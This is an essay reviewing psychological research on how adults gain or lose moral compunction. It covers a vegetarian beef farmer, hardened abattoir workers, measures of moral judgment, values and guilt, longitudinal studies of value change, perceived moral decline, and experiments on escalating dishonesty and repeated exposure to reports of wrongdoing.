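# How adults gain and lose moral compunction, and what this means for public intuitions about artificial agents

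## What moral compunction is and how change in it is measured

Moral compunction is the reluctance or unease people feel about doing, or having done, something they believe is wrong. Adults can start to feel it about acts that never used to trouble them, and can stop feeling it about acts that once did. Psychologists have studied both changes, usually as part of research on related topics such as guilt, moral judgment or the strain of violent work. Philosophers have asked which of these changes should count as learning. Two cases involving cattle illustrate the range.

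Jay Wilde grew up on a farm in Derbyshire, England, and took it over in 2011, when his father died. He switched from dairy to organic beef, although he was already a vegetarian. The Independent's *Vegetarian farmer saves cow herd from abattoir* reports that he was 59 in 2017 and had been a vegetarian for 25 years in total, so he would have started in his mid-thirties if those years were consecutive. He kept sending cattle to slaughter, but told the BBC that "it felt as if you were betraying them" (quoted in Drovers' *British Vegetarian Beef Farmer Moves Herd to Greener Pastures*). In 2017 he gave the herd (59 or 63 animals, depending on the report), worth about £45,000 as meat, to an animal sanctuary. It is hard to say when his unease began, because he said he had always wanted to give up animal production, according to AlterNet (2017), which relays the BBC.

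The other case shows the opposite change. For *Slaughtering for a living*, Victor and Barnard (2016) interviewed the 14 or 15 men (the paper gives both figures) who kill cattle at a large South African abattoir. One man recalled that at his first kill he pitied the animal and wanted to close his eyes and run. The day before the interview, he had climbed into a pen, walked up to a cow and shot it. "I feel nothing anymore", he said. But he often dreams of headless cattle hanging on the bleeding line and wakes up sweating.

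Merriam-Webster's entry for *compunction* covers both anxiety that comes from awareness of guilt and distress over an act still to come, so the feeling can concern past or future conduct. Either way, it includes the thought that one's own conduct is wrong, which makes it narrower than shock, pity or disgust. The slaughtermen's early reactions plainly mixed compunction with other feelings. Victor and Barnard heard from men who felt guilty and believed that they would have to answer for the killing when they died, but some of the reaction may have been simple horror of blood. One worker who had nightmares when he started now pushes the blood about with his boot, yet he still cannot look at a road accident. His hardening seems limited to the abattoir, and it is not obvious that the feeling he lost was a moral one.

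Compunction is also distinct from knowing what is right, reasoning about it and doing it. Wilde was uneasy for about six years without changing what he did on the farm. Someone who fiddles an expense claim every month may know that it is wrong, and be able to explain why, without feeling anything. But feeling and judgment are not fully separate. Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley, in *Moral Cognition in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, consider guilt, shame and empathy indispensable to moral judgment because these feelings help people notice things they would miss if they were detached. If they are right, a person who stops feeling uneasy may in time also stop noticing such things.

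### Rest's four components

The psychologist James Rest divided moral functioning into four components. Sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question, which means seeing what one could do, whom it would affect and how they would regard it. Judgment is working out which course is right. Motivation is putting that course ahead of other things one wants, and character is having the strength and skill to carry it through.

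A dentist could recommend the same unnecessary crowns because of a failure in moral sensitivity, motivation, character or judgment. If her sensitivity has gone, she no longer asks herself whether the recommendation is wrong when she looks at the X-ray, though she would answer correctly if a colleague asked. If her motivation has gone, she notices the problem and knows that the recommendation is wrong, but puts the income first. If her character fails, she means to stop but gives in whenever the owner of the practice pressures her. If her judgment is at fault, she has come to believe that the crowns are good care.

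Rest's list does not include compunction, which seems to belong partly with sensitivity, since a twinge can alert the dentist, and partly with motivation, since the prospect of feeling bad makes the profitable course less attractive. Compunction can also persist when another component fails, so the dentist who cannot stand up to her employer may still feel dreadful every evening.

*The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested whether the components are separate, using data from 385 dental students in five successive classes of an ethics curriculum. Each component had its own measure, and correlations among the measures ran from −.08 to .34. Even the two most strongly correlated measures shared only about 12 per cent of their variation, so a student who was good at spotting ethical problems was not reliably good at resolving them or at acting on the answer.

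The result supports Rest, with two reservations. First, noisy measures correlate weakly even when the things they measure are related, and the original raters of the sensitivity test agreed so poorly that the researchers had 120 randomly chosen portfolios scored again. Second, and more important here, the study compared students with one another and followed nobody through the loss of a component. The result therefore makes it plausible, but does not show, that a person could lose one component and keep the rest.

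### What the instruments record

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral stages dominated the field in the later twentieth century, measured moral development with an interview. The interviewer describes a dilemma, most famously that of a man who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and keeps asking why he should or should not steal it. The score depends on the reasons given and hardly at all on the verdict. Kohlberg held that an act counts as moral only if a conscious judgment of right or wrong comes before it. This oddly implies that someone who helps an injured stranger out of sheer compassion has not, strictly, acted morally. An interview built on that view will miss compunction almost entirely, because the slaughterman could have given the same reasons in his first week and in his tenth year.

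Rest turned Kohlberg's interview into a multiple-choice test, the Defining Issues Test, in which people read similar dilemmas and then rate and rank ready-made considerations by importance. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replaced Kohlberg's stages with schemas, which are general patterns of thought that people bring to problems. They also said that theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for "macromorality", meaning a society's institutions, rules and roles, as opposed to people's face-to-face dealings. Much everyday compunction arises in those dealings, such as over lying to a friend or passing on a secret. The test is quick to give and easy to compare across decades, but it measures only judgment.

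Value questionnaires come a little closer. People rate how much they care about values such as fairness, loyalty or helping others. Related scales measure moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. Lapsley and colleagues describe moral identity as a strong predictor of many kinds of moral behaviour. But these tools measure the standards people endorse, so someone who keeps the same standards but loses the discomfort will give the same answers as before.

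Observing people's behaviour avoids relying on their word, but it is poor evidence about compunction because conduct has so many other causes. Lapsley and colleagues note that moral judgment and moral behaviour often correlate only modestly. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri writes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that even beliefs about honesty that people acquire in childhood tend to be uncorrelated with how they behave. A researcher who counted the cattle leaving Wilde's farm, for example, would have recorded no moral change until 2017, and then a very large one.

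The instrument nearest to compunction is probably a questionnaire about guilt. Cohen (2011), in *Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale (GASP)*, sets out sixteen short scenarios, and respondents say on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to react in the way described. Four of the items ask about feeling bad over something one has done:

- keeping the extra change after a shop assistant miscounts
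- secretly committing a felony
- hiding a wine stain on a colleague's new carpet under a chair
- telling lies that nobody ever discovers

In all four items nobody finds out, so fear of exposure doesn't affect the answers. Another four measure the intention to do better afterwards, and the remaining eight measure shame, mostly in situations where other people know. Because respondents predict their feelings, the items also measure the forward-looking part of compunction. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Good, the Bad, and the Guilty* likewise distinguishes guilt-prone people's expectation of feeling bad, which they have before they do anything wrong, from feeling guilty afterwards.

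Even so, we would have learned little about either man from the scale. It measures a general tendency across a wide range of transgressions, from a hidden wine stain to a felony, whereas each man's feelings changed about one particular act. The slaughterman might be as uneasy as ever about keeping a shop's money. To measure his change, someone would have had to ask him a question like Cohen's about killing cattle, once in his first week and again years later. Victor and Barnard had only his memory of the first kill. Nearly all evidence of this sort has the same weakness, because people who feel nothing now may overestimate or underestimate how much they once felt. His dreams are a further complication, since he would presumably report no unease on a questionnaire.

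### Averages, rankings and generations

Researchers who have scores from the same people at two times can measure mean-level change, which is change in the group's average, and rank-order stability, which is how much people keep their position relative to one another. Either can change without the other. For example, if five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point guilt questionnaire and each later scores two points higher, the average rises but their order stays the same. If the highest and lowest scorers instead trade scores, the order changes but the average stays the same.

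| Person | First score | Later, if all rise by one point | Later, if top and bottom trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Eva | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| *Average* | *3* | *4* | *3* |

When everyone rises by a point, as in the middle column, the average rises but the ranking stays the same. When people trade places, the average stays at 3 even though four of the five have changed, Ana and Eva by a great deal. So neither a stable ranking nor a flat average is evidence that individuals haven't changed. If Wilde and the slaughterman were in one sample, for example, their changes might cancel out in the average.

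A cohort effect is a difference between age groups that comes from when people were born rather than from ageing. Suppose we had only the first column, from a single survey, and that Ana is 30, Ben 40, and so on up to Eva at 70. Scores would then be a point higher for each decade of age. This could mean that compunction grows as people age, or that none of the five has ever changed and each generation grew up with laxer standards than the one before. Following the same people for years removes that ambiguity but leaves another, because a rise between 1990 and 2020 could come from growing older or from something that happened to everybody in those years.

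### Accepted norms and correct ones

Norms shift for everybody, and people's unease often shifts with them. Bicchieri treats a social norm as existing only so long as people hold certain beliefs about one another. On her account, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that those others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Their own opinion of the behaviour is a separate, personal normative belief, and what they think others expect often predicts their behaviour better.

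People's beliefs about what others would do can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a group of landlords who all said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple but guessed only half of other landlords would. A rule against such tenants could survive among them even if none of them privately supported it.

In Bicchieri's usage, moral norms differ from social norms in being unconditional. "Nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a similar excuse would not work for killing prisoners. She grants that the line is debatable, but it suggests a rough way to check whether a particular feeling of compunction is moral, by asking whether the person would still feel it if everyone else did the same thing. The check is needed because people who have internalized a social norm may also feel guilt and shame at the mere thought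 of breaking it, even when nobody would enforce it.

An accepted norm is a standard that most members of a community follow, endorse and expect one another to follow. This definition is stricter than Bicchieri's definition of a social norm because the endorsement has to be real, so the landlords' imagined rule would not qualify. An accepted norm can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and Bicchieri cites codes of honour killing. A man brought up under such a code might feel genuine compunction at sparing his sister. Bicchieri thinks that people have an ingrained tendency to treat what is as what ought to be, which would explain why the discomfort of breaking a bad norm can feel so much like conscience.

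The accepted norm also depends on the community. The slaughterman's work was ordinary on the killing floor, but one of his colleagues was ashamed of the job and lied to outsiders about where he worked, because people stopped liking him as soon as they knew.

"Gain" and "loss" of compunction therefore describe only a change in how readily an act troubles someone. A person can lose compunction by ceasing to feel guilty about something harmless, or gain it by starting to feel guilty without good reason. Wilde gained compunction and the slaughterman lost it, but whether either man's moral view became more accurate depends on whether it is wrong to kill cattle for food, and we can't determine that from either man's feelings.

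## How much adults change on average

On average, adults change slowly in moral matters, mostly in ways people would call growing up. Over ten or twenty years, they put more weight on helping others and on social order, and less on success and power. Their reasoning about moral dilemmas also becomes more sophisticated, at least in early adulthood. The long-term studies below measured judgments, values and personality traits. None included a question about how bad people would feel about doing something wrong, so the findings bear only indirectly on compunction.

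### Reasoning about dilemmas

Kohlberg began the best-known study of how moral reasoning changes over time in the 1950s, when he interviewed boys from the Chicago area who were 10, 13 or 16 years old. He, Anne Colby and colleagues re-interviewed 58 of them every three or four years for two decades and published the results in 1983. The participants moved up through Kohlberg's stages in the order he had predicted, and they scored at a lower stage than before in only about one re-interview in twenty. Their average score was still rising in their thirties. But much of the rise happened in adolescence, and the sample included no women. Cheryl Armon and Theo Dawson later re-interviewed a smaller group, ranging from young children to old people, over about 13 years and found that adults kept advancing, but more slowly than children.

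Kitchener, King and colleagues (1984), in *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults*, gave Rest's multiple-choice test to 61 people in late adolescence or early adulthood in 1977 and again in 1979. Their scores rose significantly. The same people did not change on a test of ego development (roughly, how maturely someone understands themselves and others), so the rise was not part of a general spurt in maturity. The rise could partly reflect practice, because everyone had taken the test before.

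Both instruments score the reasons people give. In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016) looked instead at what people say they would do. They used answers that Harvard students gave in the 1960s, when the college enrolled only men, to 16 questions in which loyalty to a friend conflicts with a rule. As freshmen and again as seniors, the students said whether they would, for example, mark a friend's exam leniently so that he passes or, as a drama critic, praise a friend's bad play. Between 197 and 519 of them completed each measure, depending on the year.

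By their senior year, the students on average felt more obligation to their friends and were more willing to break the rule for them. Kohlberg's work might lead readers to expect the opposite, because he ranked reasoning from personal loyalty below reasoning from society's rules, but a person can have sophisticated reasons for protecting a friend. Bollich and colleagues decline to call either choice the moral one. The students may have felt worse by then about letting a friend down, or less bad about breaking a rule. Their stronger sense of obligation suggests the first, but the questionnaire didn't measure unease about breaking the rule.

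The size of the shift is hard to interpret. For decisions, the published estimate is 0.40 on a scale from 1 (never helping the friend) to 2 (always helping). If that were a plain average rise, the students would have gone from siding with the friend about half the time to nearly nine times in ten, which seems too much for four years of college. The estimate may instead be one term in a statistical model that let students' change depend on where they started. In that case, we could infer little from it alone about how far the average moved.

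### Values

Value questionnaires bear more directly on moral concern. Many researchers use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into four groups:

- self-transcendence, which covers the welfare of other people and of nature
- self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power
- conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition
- openness to change, which covers pleasure, excitement and independence

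Researchers long assumed that people settle their values by early adulthood. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues tested this assumption on two German samples in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023). They followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers for 18 years from 1999, when the group's average age was 28. They also used data from 1990 to 2016 on 19,566 people in a nationally representative survey. In both samples, all four groups of values kept changing up to about the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, and self-enhancement fell. Openness to change fell in the general population but followed a curve among the activists.

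The questions in the general survey measured less than the labels suggest. Its organizers had not designed it around Schwartz's scheme, so Smallenbroek and colleagues had to match its items to his groups. They measured "conservation" with two items, the importance of having a happy partnership and of having children. If people care more about those things at 38 than at 22, that probably has more to do with starting a family than with becoming morally stricter. The self-transcendence items, which cover helping others and being socially and politically active, fit their label better.

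Cohort effects cannot explain much of the German result, because nearly all the people in each sample were born within about a decade of one another. But shared events could explain some of it. The people in the general survey went from their twenties to their forties between German reunification and 2016, and a generation that aged in quieter times might have changed differently.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied a wider range of ages, which let them compare generations as well as follow individuals. Their sample was 10,860 Dutch adults between 25 and 70, who answered up to eight surveys over 11 years, and about three on average. They accounted for economic growth and unemployment, which affect people's answers, and left out 2020 because of the pandemic. Universalism, which here meant valuing peace, freedom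 and equality, became more important throughout adulthood, and the generations differed little. However, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's score on each value, so someone's universalism score can rise simply because they have lost interest in excitement.

Leijen and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same Dutch panel and attributed more to differences between generations. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, that analysis found that individuals came to value universalism more over time, but that each generation rated it lower than the one before. It included only the 1,599 people who had answered every year, and people who care about others may be more likely to keep answering surveys.

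Smallenbroek and Stanciu also summarize a New Zealand study that shows why age comparisons can mislead. Milfont and colleagues surveyed adults between 25 and 75 from 2009 to 2012. Older people rated self-transcendence higher than younger people did, but the average person's rating fell over the three years. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that people grow more caring as they age, but the second would suggest the reverse. The age difference could be a cohort effect, or something in those particular years may have lowered everyone's ratings, and three years is too short a time to tell.

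The American results are consistent with the German and Dutch ones. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) surveyed 864 adults, aged 36 on average, and tried to survey them three more times, starting about a year later. They used eight scales that contrast narrow self-interest with concern for a wider community. As people grew older, they scored lower on materialism and "unmitigated self-interest" (treating one's own interest as the main source of good in life) and higher on collectivism (giving priority to duty, obligation and social harmony). Their rankings relative to one another were almost as stable as they are for personality traits.

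About a third of the participants had dropped out by the last survey, which could bias the result if the more selfish ones left. Participants' beliefs about maturity could also bias it. Thalmayer and colleagues cite research in which large majorities of young Americans and Israelis said that becoming a mature adult means becoming less self-oriented. People who believe that may describe themselves as less selfish at 40 than at 30 partly because they think they ought to be.

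A recent age comparison suggests that moral concern does not simply widen as adults get older. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) analysed questionnaire answers from 1,659 people in Britain and about 830 in the United States. The questionnaire was based on "moral foundations", the theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct kinds of concern. Older people scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on equality, which here includes the idea that people should have similar outcomes. Concern about suffering did not vary with age, but so many people scored near the top of that scale that a difference would have been hard to detect.

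Each year of age made only a small difference, but the differences add up. Zakharin and Bates estimate that an 80-year-old would score 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old on a combined measure of loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (the view that rewards should match effort). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical 80-year-old would score above nearly four in five 18-year-olds. Zakharin and Bates suggest that experience may teach people the value of authority and tradition. But everyone answered only once, so it could equally be that today's 80-year-olds learned to respect authority as children and never changed their minds.

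### Traits and moral identity

Psychologists have tracked changes in personality in far more people than changes in values. *Personality Stability and Change*, a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combines data on average change from 242,542 people. Their traits changed toward greater maturity, though slightly less over a lifetime than earlier reviews had estimated. People's rankings relative to their peers became more stable until about the age of 25, with little sign of a further increase after that. This suggests that a 50-year-old is about as likely as a 30-year-old to change rank, so people do not seem to become steadily more set in their ways.

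Only some personality traits have much moral content. Agreeable people are sympathetic and warm, and conscientious people are dependable and keep to rules. People who score low on these traits are more prone to antisocial and criminal behaviour. Krettenauer, Murua and Jia (2016), in *Age-Related Differences in Moral Identity Across Adulthood*, cite evidence that both traits rise most between 20 and 45, along with emotional stability. In those years people become partners, parents and supervisors, roles that require them to be more considerate and self-controlled.

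Emotional stability, however, may reduce compunction. The 2022 meta-analysis found that emotional stability grows consistently over the lifespan, and by more than psychologists had thought. Emotionally stable people are less prone to distress, and compunction is a kind of distress. Someone who becomes calmer with age could therefore feel less bad about a lie at 50 than at 25, even if they condemn it just as firmly. Maturity, as personality psychologists define it, could then make people more considerate and less prone to guilt. This is speculation, but it is one reason not to treat growth in "mature" traits as growth in compunction.

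There is little direct evidence on whether being moral becomes more central to people's self-image as they become more considerate, though one might expect it to. *What Develops in Moral Identities?* (Krettenauer and Hertz, 2015) reviewed research on moral identity and found no age trend in adolescence or young adulthood, when most theories say it forms. Only two of the studies it cites on adolescents followed the same people over time, and both stopped in late adolescence.

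Krettenauer and colleagues then extended the age range by comparing 252 people between 14 and 65 on a single occasion. They found that moral values were more important to older participants' sense of who they were. This need not contradict the review, because a trend could begin after young adulthood. The method also differed. Earlier researchers had mostly given people a fixed list of virtues such as kindness and fairness, whereas these participants picked the qualities that defined a moral person for them and rated how much each mattered in the family, at school or work, and in the community. Following rules and thinking for oneself featured more among the older participants. So both the content and the strength of moral identity may change with age, and a fixed list would miss part of that change. As with moral foundations, though, a comparison made once can't separate the effects of ageing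 from differences between generations.

### Generosity and crime

Older adults tend to behave more generously than younger ones. *The effect of conversation on altruism* describes a meta-analysis of 16 studies (1,581 participants) in which older people were more altruistic on measures ranging from questionnaires to games played for money. It also describes a study of 408 Tokyo residents in which generosity was higher among older participants across five such games. But Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?*, note that under some conditions researchers have found no such advantage.

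Older people may give more because they can better afford to. According to *Moderating role of age in the relationship between ingroup range and intention*, a meta-analysis found that the difference remained after controlling for income and education. This weakens the explanation, but income is a poor guide to what retired people can afford, since someone with a small pension may also have a paid-off house and considerable savings. These studies also compare different people at one time, so the difference could be a cohort effect.

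Crime provides better evidence of change within individuals, because researchers can use police and court records to trace the same people for decades. The criminologists John Laub and Robert Sampson followed men whom Massachusetts had sent to reform schools as boys, using records that ran up to the age of 70. Offending eventually fell in every group, including among the most persistent offenders. Because the study compares each man with his younger self, his year of birth cannot explain the fall, although the prosperity of post-war America may have helped.

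It is harder to tell whether these men's consciences changed, because their criminal records would look the same either way. Laub and Sampson attribute much of the change in their behavior to marriage, steady work and military service, which gave the men a routine, something to lose, and people who kept an eye on them. A man who gives up burglary because his wife would leave him may feel no worse about burglary than he did at 19. He might feel worse about it later, once he has his own house and friends who have never stolen anything.

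### The belief that other people are getting worse

Many people would find this hard to believe. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality was changing, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said morality had got worse. They were as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys from 59 other countries gave much the same result.

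If morality had fallen that steadily, people's descriptions of the present should have become more negative too. To test this, Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered a second set of 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether anyone had assaulted or mugged the respondent in the past year, or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. Pollsters had repeated the questions over at least ten years between 1965 and 2020, and nearly 4.5 million Americans had answered them. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers, so people described the present about as favourably in 2020 as they had decades before.

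They suggest that the sense of decline arises partly because people hear more about bad behaviour than good, especially through the news, which makes the present look worse than it is. They also suggest that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If so, people should perceive less decline in those they know well and over times they can't remember. To test the first prediction, they asked 283 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people had been in 2005 and were in 2020. On average, respondents thought that people in general who had been adults in both years had become worse by 0.15 of a point, but that the people in their own lives had become better by 0.23.

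The two impressions can hardly both be accurate. Most people are in somebody's circle of family, friends and colleagues, so if everyone's acquaintances are improving, the public should be improving too. If people drop acquaintances who get worse, that could partly explain the conflict. It seems more likely that the answers depend heavily on what comes to mind when people think of a stranger or a friend.

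The second prediction also held. Respondents saw no moral decline in the decades before they were born, which implies that they thought it began around the time of their birth. Transparent Replications repeated this test with 533 people and found the same pattern (*Report #10*, 2024). Older respondents in the original study saw more total decline, but only because they were judging a longer period. Their estimates of decline per year were no higher than those of younger respondents.

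General impressions are poor evidence of moral change. When people say that doctors, soldiers or the young no longer have any scruples, they are expressing a belief that survey respondents have held for at least 70 years, whatever was happening around them. A colleague's opinion that someone has mellowed is not much more reliable, because people tend to see improvement in those they know. Memories of one's own first reactions may also be unreliable if unpleasant feelings fade with time, although Mastroianni and Gilbert asked only about other people.

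Their evidence is weaker on whether morality has stayed the same. The second set of surveys also relies on what people say about themselves and those around them. These surveys compare whole populations at different dates, and the members of those populations change as old people die and young people reach adulthood, so they cannot show whether individuals change as they age. They also mostly concern ordinary decency, such as helping and being polite, where standards are fairly constant. When pollsters asked about issues where norms had shifted, many people did see progress. 59 per cent said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 per cent said the same about gay people. Everyday kindness could therefore stay steady even if what people feel guilty about changed a lot.

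### What an average can hide

Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, as in the earlier example of five people, and Krettenauer and Hertz suggest that this may happen with moral identity. Rank-order stability gives a rough estimate of how many people could be changing in the opposite direction from the average.

Suppose that scores are equally spread out at two times and that the correlation between them is *r*, where 1 means that everyone keeps the same position. If the standard deviation of the scores is 1, the variance of individual changes is 1 + 1 − 2*r*, or 2(1 − *r*), and their standard deviation is the square root of that. When *r* is 0.5, the standard deviation of the changes is 1, so people's changes vary as much as their scores do. If the changes also follow a bell curve, the share of people whose scores fall is as follows.

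| Rank-order stability (*r*) | Share who fall if the average is flat | If the average rises by 0.2 standard deviations | If the average rises by 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 33% | 13% |

In Bollich and colleagues' study, the correlations over four years were 0.52 for obligation to a friend and 0.53 for decisions, after allowing for measurement error. If the correlation were 0.5, the average stayed the same, and scores were normally distributed with the same spread both times, about one person in six would fall by a full standard deviation or more, and as many would rise by that much. Real scores will not fit these assumptions exactly, and other falls may be trivially small.

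Bollich and colleagues found that the students clearly differed in how much they changed. This doesn't show how many, if any, moved towards the rules while their classmates moved towards their friends, since some could just have changed less than others. To find out, one would have to look at what happened to each student at Harvard.

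## How repetition weakens compunction

People who repeatedly do something questionable, or repeatedly hear about it, may become less bothered by it. Psychologists usually explain this by habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. The act, or the report of it, arouses a little less unease or anger each time. Because people rely partly on these feelings to judge how wrong something is, the act then seems less serious. And if unease was keeping a person's lies small, she can now tell a bigger one without feeling any worse than she did at the start.

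The effects of repeatedly doing wrong and of repeatedly hearing about it need separate evidence. A man who fiddles his expenses every month can lose compunction about his own conduct, but one who keeps reading about a company's fraud mostly feels anger at other people, and if that anger fades he may be no readier to commit fraud himself. Repetition also doesn't always weaken compunction. Jay Wilde, the Derbyshire farmer, sent cattle to slaughter for about six years and stayed uneasy throughout. One possible reason, suggested by research on habituation, is that responses to weak stimuli generally fade fastest and responses to very strong ones may not fade at all.

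### Repeated dishonesty

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on doing wrong. Volunteers in London looked at photographs of glass jars containing between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner on how much money was in each. The partner, actually an accomplice of the researchers, supposedly had a smaller picture and less time. Volunteers believed the partner thought accurate estimates would earn both of them more. But in some blocks of 60 trials, the volunteer stood to earn more if the partner guessed too high, and so had an incentive to exaggerate.

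Garrett and colleagues measured the lies without telling anyone to lie or relying on confessions. They subtracted the advice each person gave about a jar when honesty paid from the advice they gave about the same jar when exaggeration paid. If someone put a jar at £22 in the first case and £30 in the second, the lie was £8.

Among the 55 people in the first experiment, lies averaged about £7 when they helped the adviser and hurt the partner, and about £13 when they helped both. Both kinds of lie grew over the 60 trials. When lying would have cost the adviser money, people hardly lied and their advice showed no such growth. In *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary on the experiment, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) describe the growth as small but gradual. A second experiment, with 25 people, found that lies grew when only the adviser gained but not reliably when only the partner did.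 This makes it unlikely that the growth came simply from people getting tired or careless with the figures.

Twenty-five of the volunteers in the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers concentrated on areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, mainly the amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the brain. Because the lies were growing, they tested whether a lie *of a given size* came with less activity later in the block. They multiplied the size of each lie by the number of trials left, which gives a £5 lie a weight of 300 on the first trial and 30 when six trials remain. When lying benefited the adviser at the partner's expense, activity correlated with this weighted figure even after they had allowed for the size of the lie and the passage of time.

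They also found that the more the activity per pound of lying dropped from one trial to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. As a check, they paired each person's scans with someone else's lies a thousand times, and more than 95 per cent of these attempts failed to reproduce the result.

So the amygdala's response fell before the larger lie came, as the habituation account predicts. But the scans can't show what the volunteers felt, if they felt anything. The amygdala responds to many emotional events, including some pleasant ones, and Garrett and colleagues warn against inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region. Engelmann and Fehr want future experiments to record bodily arousal and ask people what they feel. Even that might not separate guilt from worry about being found out. A volunteer who has exaggerated forty times without consequences has good reason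 to worry less, and her conscience might not have changed.

Some older evidence suggests that arousal restrains cheating. In a 1960s study cited by Garrett and colleagues, students who took and responded to a mild drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because fear of getting caught also causes arousal.

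The scanning result also comes from a field with a poor record. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 statistical results from 99 articles published before 2019. He estimated that only about 38 per cent of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. The results clustered just past the threshold for significance (a p-value of 0.05), a sign that many failures had gone unpublished. One published failure was a 2018 attempt by a large group of laboratories to confirm that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments.

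Bartoš stresses that his estimate describes the literature and not any one article, and that some replications have succeeded. Still, the two main brain findings have p-values of 0.027 and 0.021, which are high enough to cause concern. The evidence that lies grew when they hurt the partner is stronger, with a p-value of 0.001. No independent team seems to have repeated the scanning with a larger sample.

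### Small steps and large ones

Garrett's volunteers set their own pace, whereas Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues controlled it in *The slippery slope* (2015). In four multi-round studies, they gave some people gradually larger chances to cheat and others an abrupt, large one. Cheating was more common when the chances grew gradually. The researchers attributed this mainly to small lapses being easy to excuse, so the result does not depend on anyone's feelings having faded. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, they could prevent cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. If so, this kind of slide is fairly easy to interrupt, at least in a laboratory.

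The four experiments that Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* suggest the opposite. Nils Köbis and colleagues had people play a bidding game in which players could bribe an official. Players were more likely to offer a serious bribe if they could do so straight away than if they had to begin with a smaller favour.

These findings may both be right, because the games differ. Someone who can win the prize with a single bribe can tell herself that she will do it only once, whereas someone who works up to it has to do wrong twice for the same reward. When each small theft pays a little and nobody objects, people have more reason to continue. People also differ in how readily they escalate. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that people who justified one wrong went on to another mainly when they had a weak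 moral identity.

We therefore can't assume that every large fraud grew out of smaller ones. Fraudsters often say that theirs did. Engelmann and Fehr quote Bernard Madoff, as his secretary remembered him, explaining that you take a little, "get comfortable with that", and it snowballs. But this story also flatters the fraudster, because it presents a large decision as something that happened to him gradually.

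### Repeated reports of wrongdoing

People who read about the same misdeed more than once judge it slightly less harshly. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) showed this in seven experiments with 3,301 participants. Participants rated acts such as sharing fake news or making a dubious business deal as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already seen the same description, and they had weaker negative feelings about those acts. The effect disappeared when Effron told people to judge by reason and not emotion. This is the best evidence that repetition softens people's judgments by weakening their emotional reaction, although the instruction may also have led them to answer more carefully.

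Effron's participants saw the descriptions only minutes apart. To test whether the effect holds in ordinary life, Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), sent news headlines to the phones of 607 American adults, five a day for 15 days. Some headlines described invented corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and appeared between one and 15 times. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the behavior was in eight of these headlines and eight new ones, from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100.

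New headlines had an average rating of 80.85, and repeated ones 79.40. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the difference at 1.43 points, about half the difference Effron found with similar headlines in the laboratory. The 1.43-point difference is 0.12 of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 would judge the repeated headlines more leniently, and the other 45 would judge them more harshly.

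The first repetitions mattered most. In the model, ratings fell by 0.80 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of viewings, counting the one on the day of the ratings. Each doubling lowers a rating by a little over half a point, and 16 viewings lower it by about 2.2 points compared with one. By this curve, someone would have to see the headline more than a quarter of a million times for their rating to fall by ten points. The curve isn't reliable that far out, but it gives an idea of how weak the effect is.

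Most of the change was associated with weaker anger, and a smaller part with seeing the act as less unusual. Pillai and colleagues note that this kind of analysis cannot prove that the anger caused the judgment. People also found repeated headlines somewhat easier to believe than new ones (51 versus 47 on a 100-point scale).

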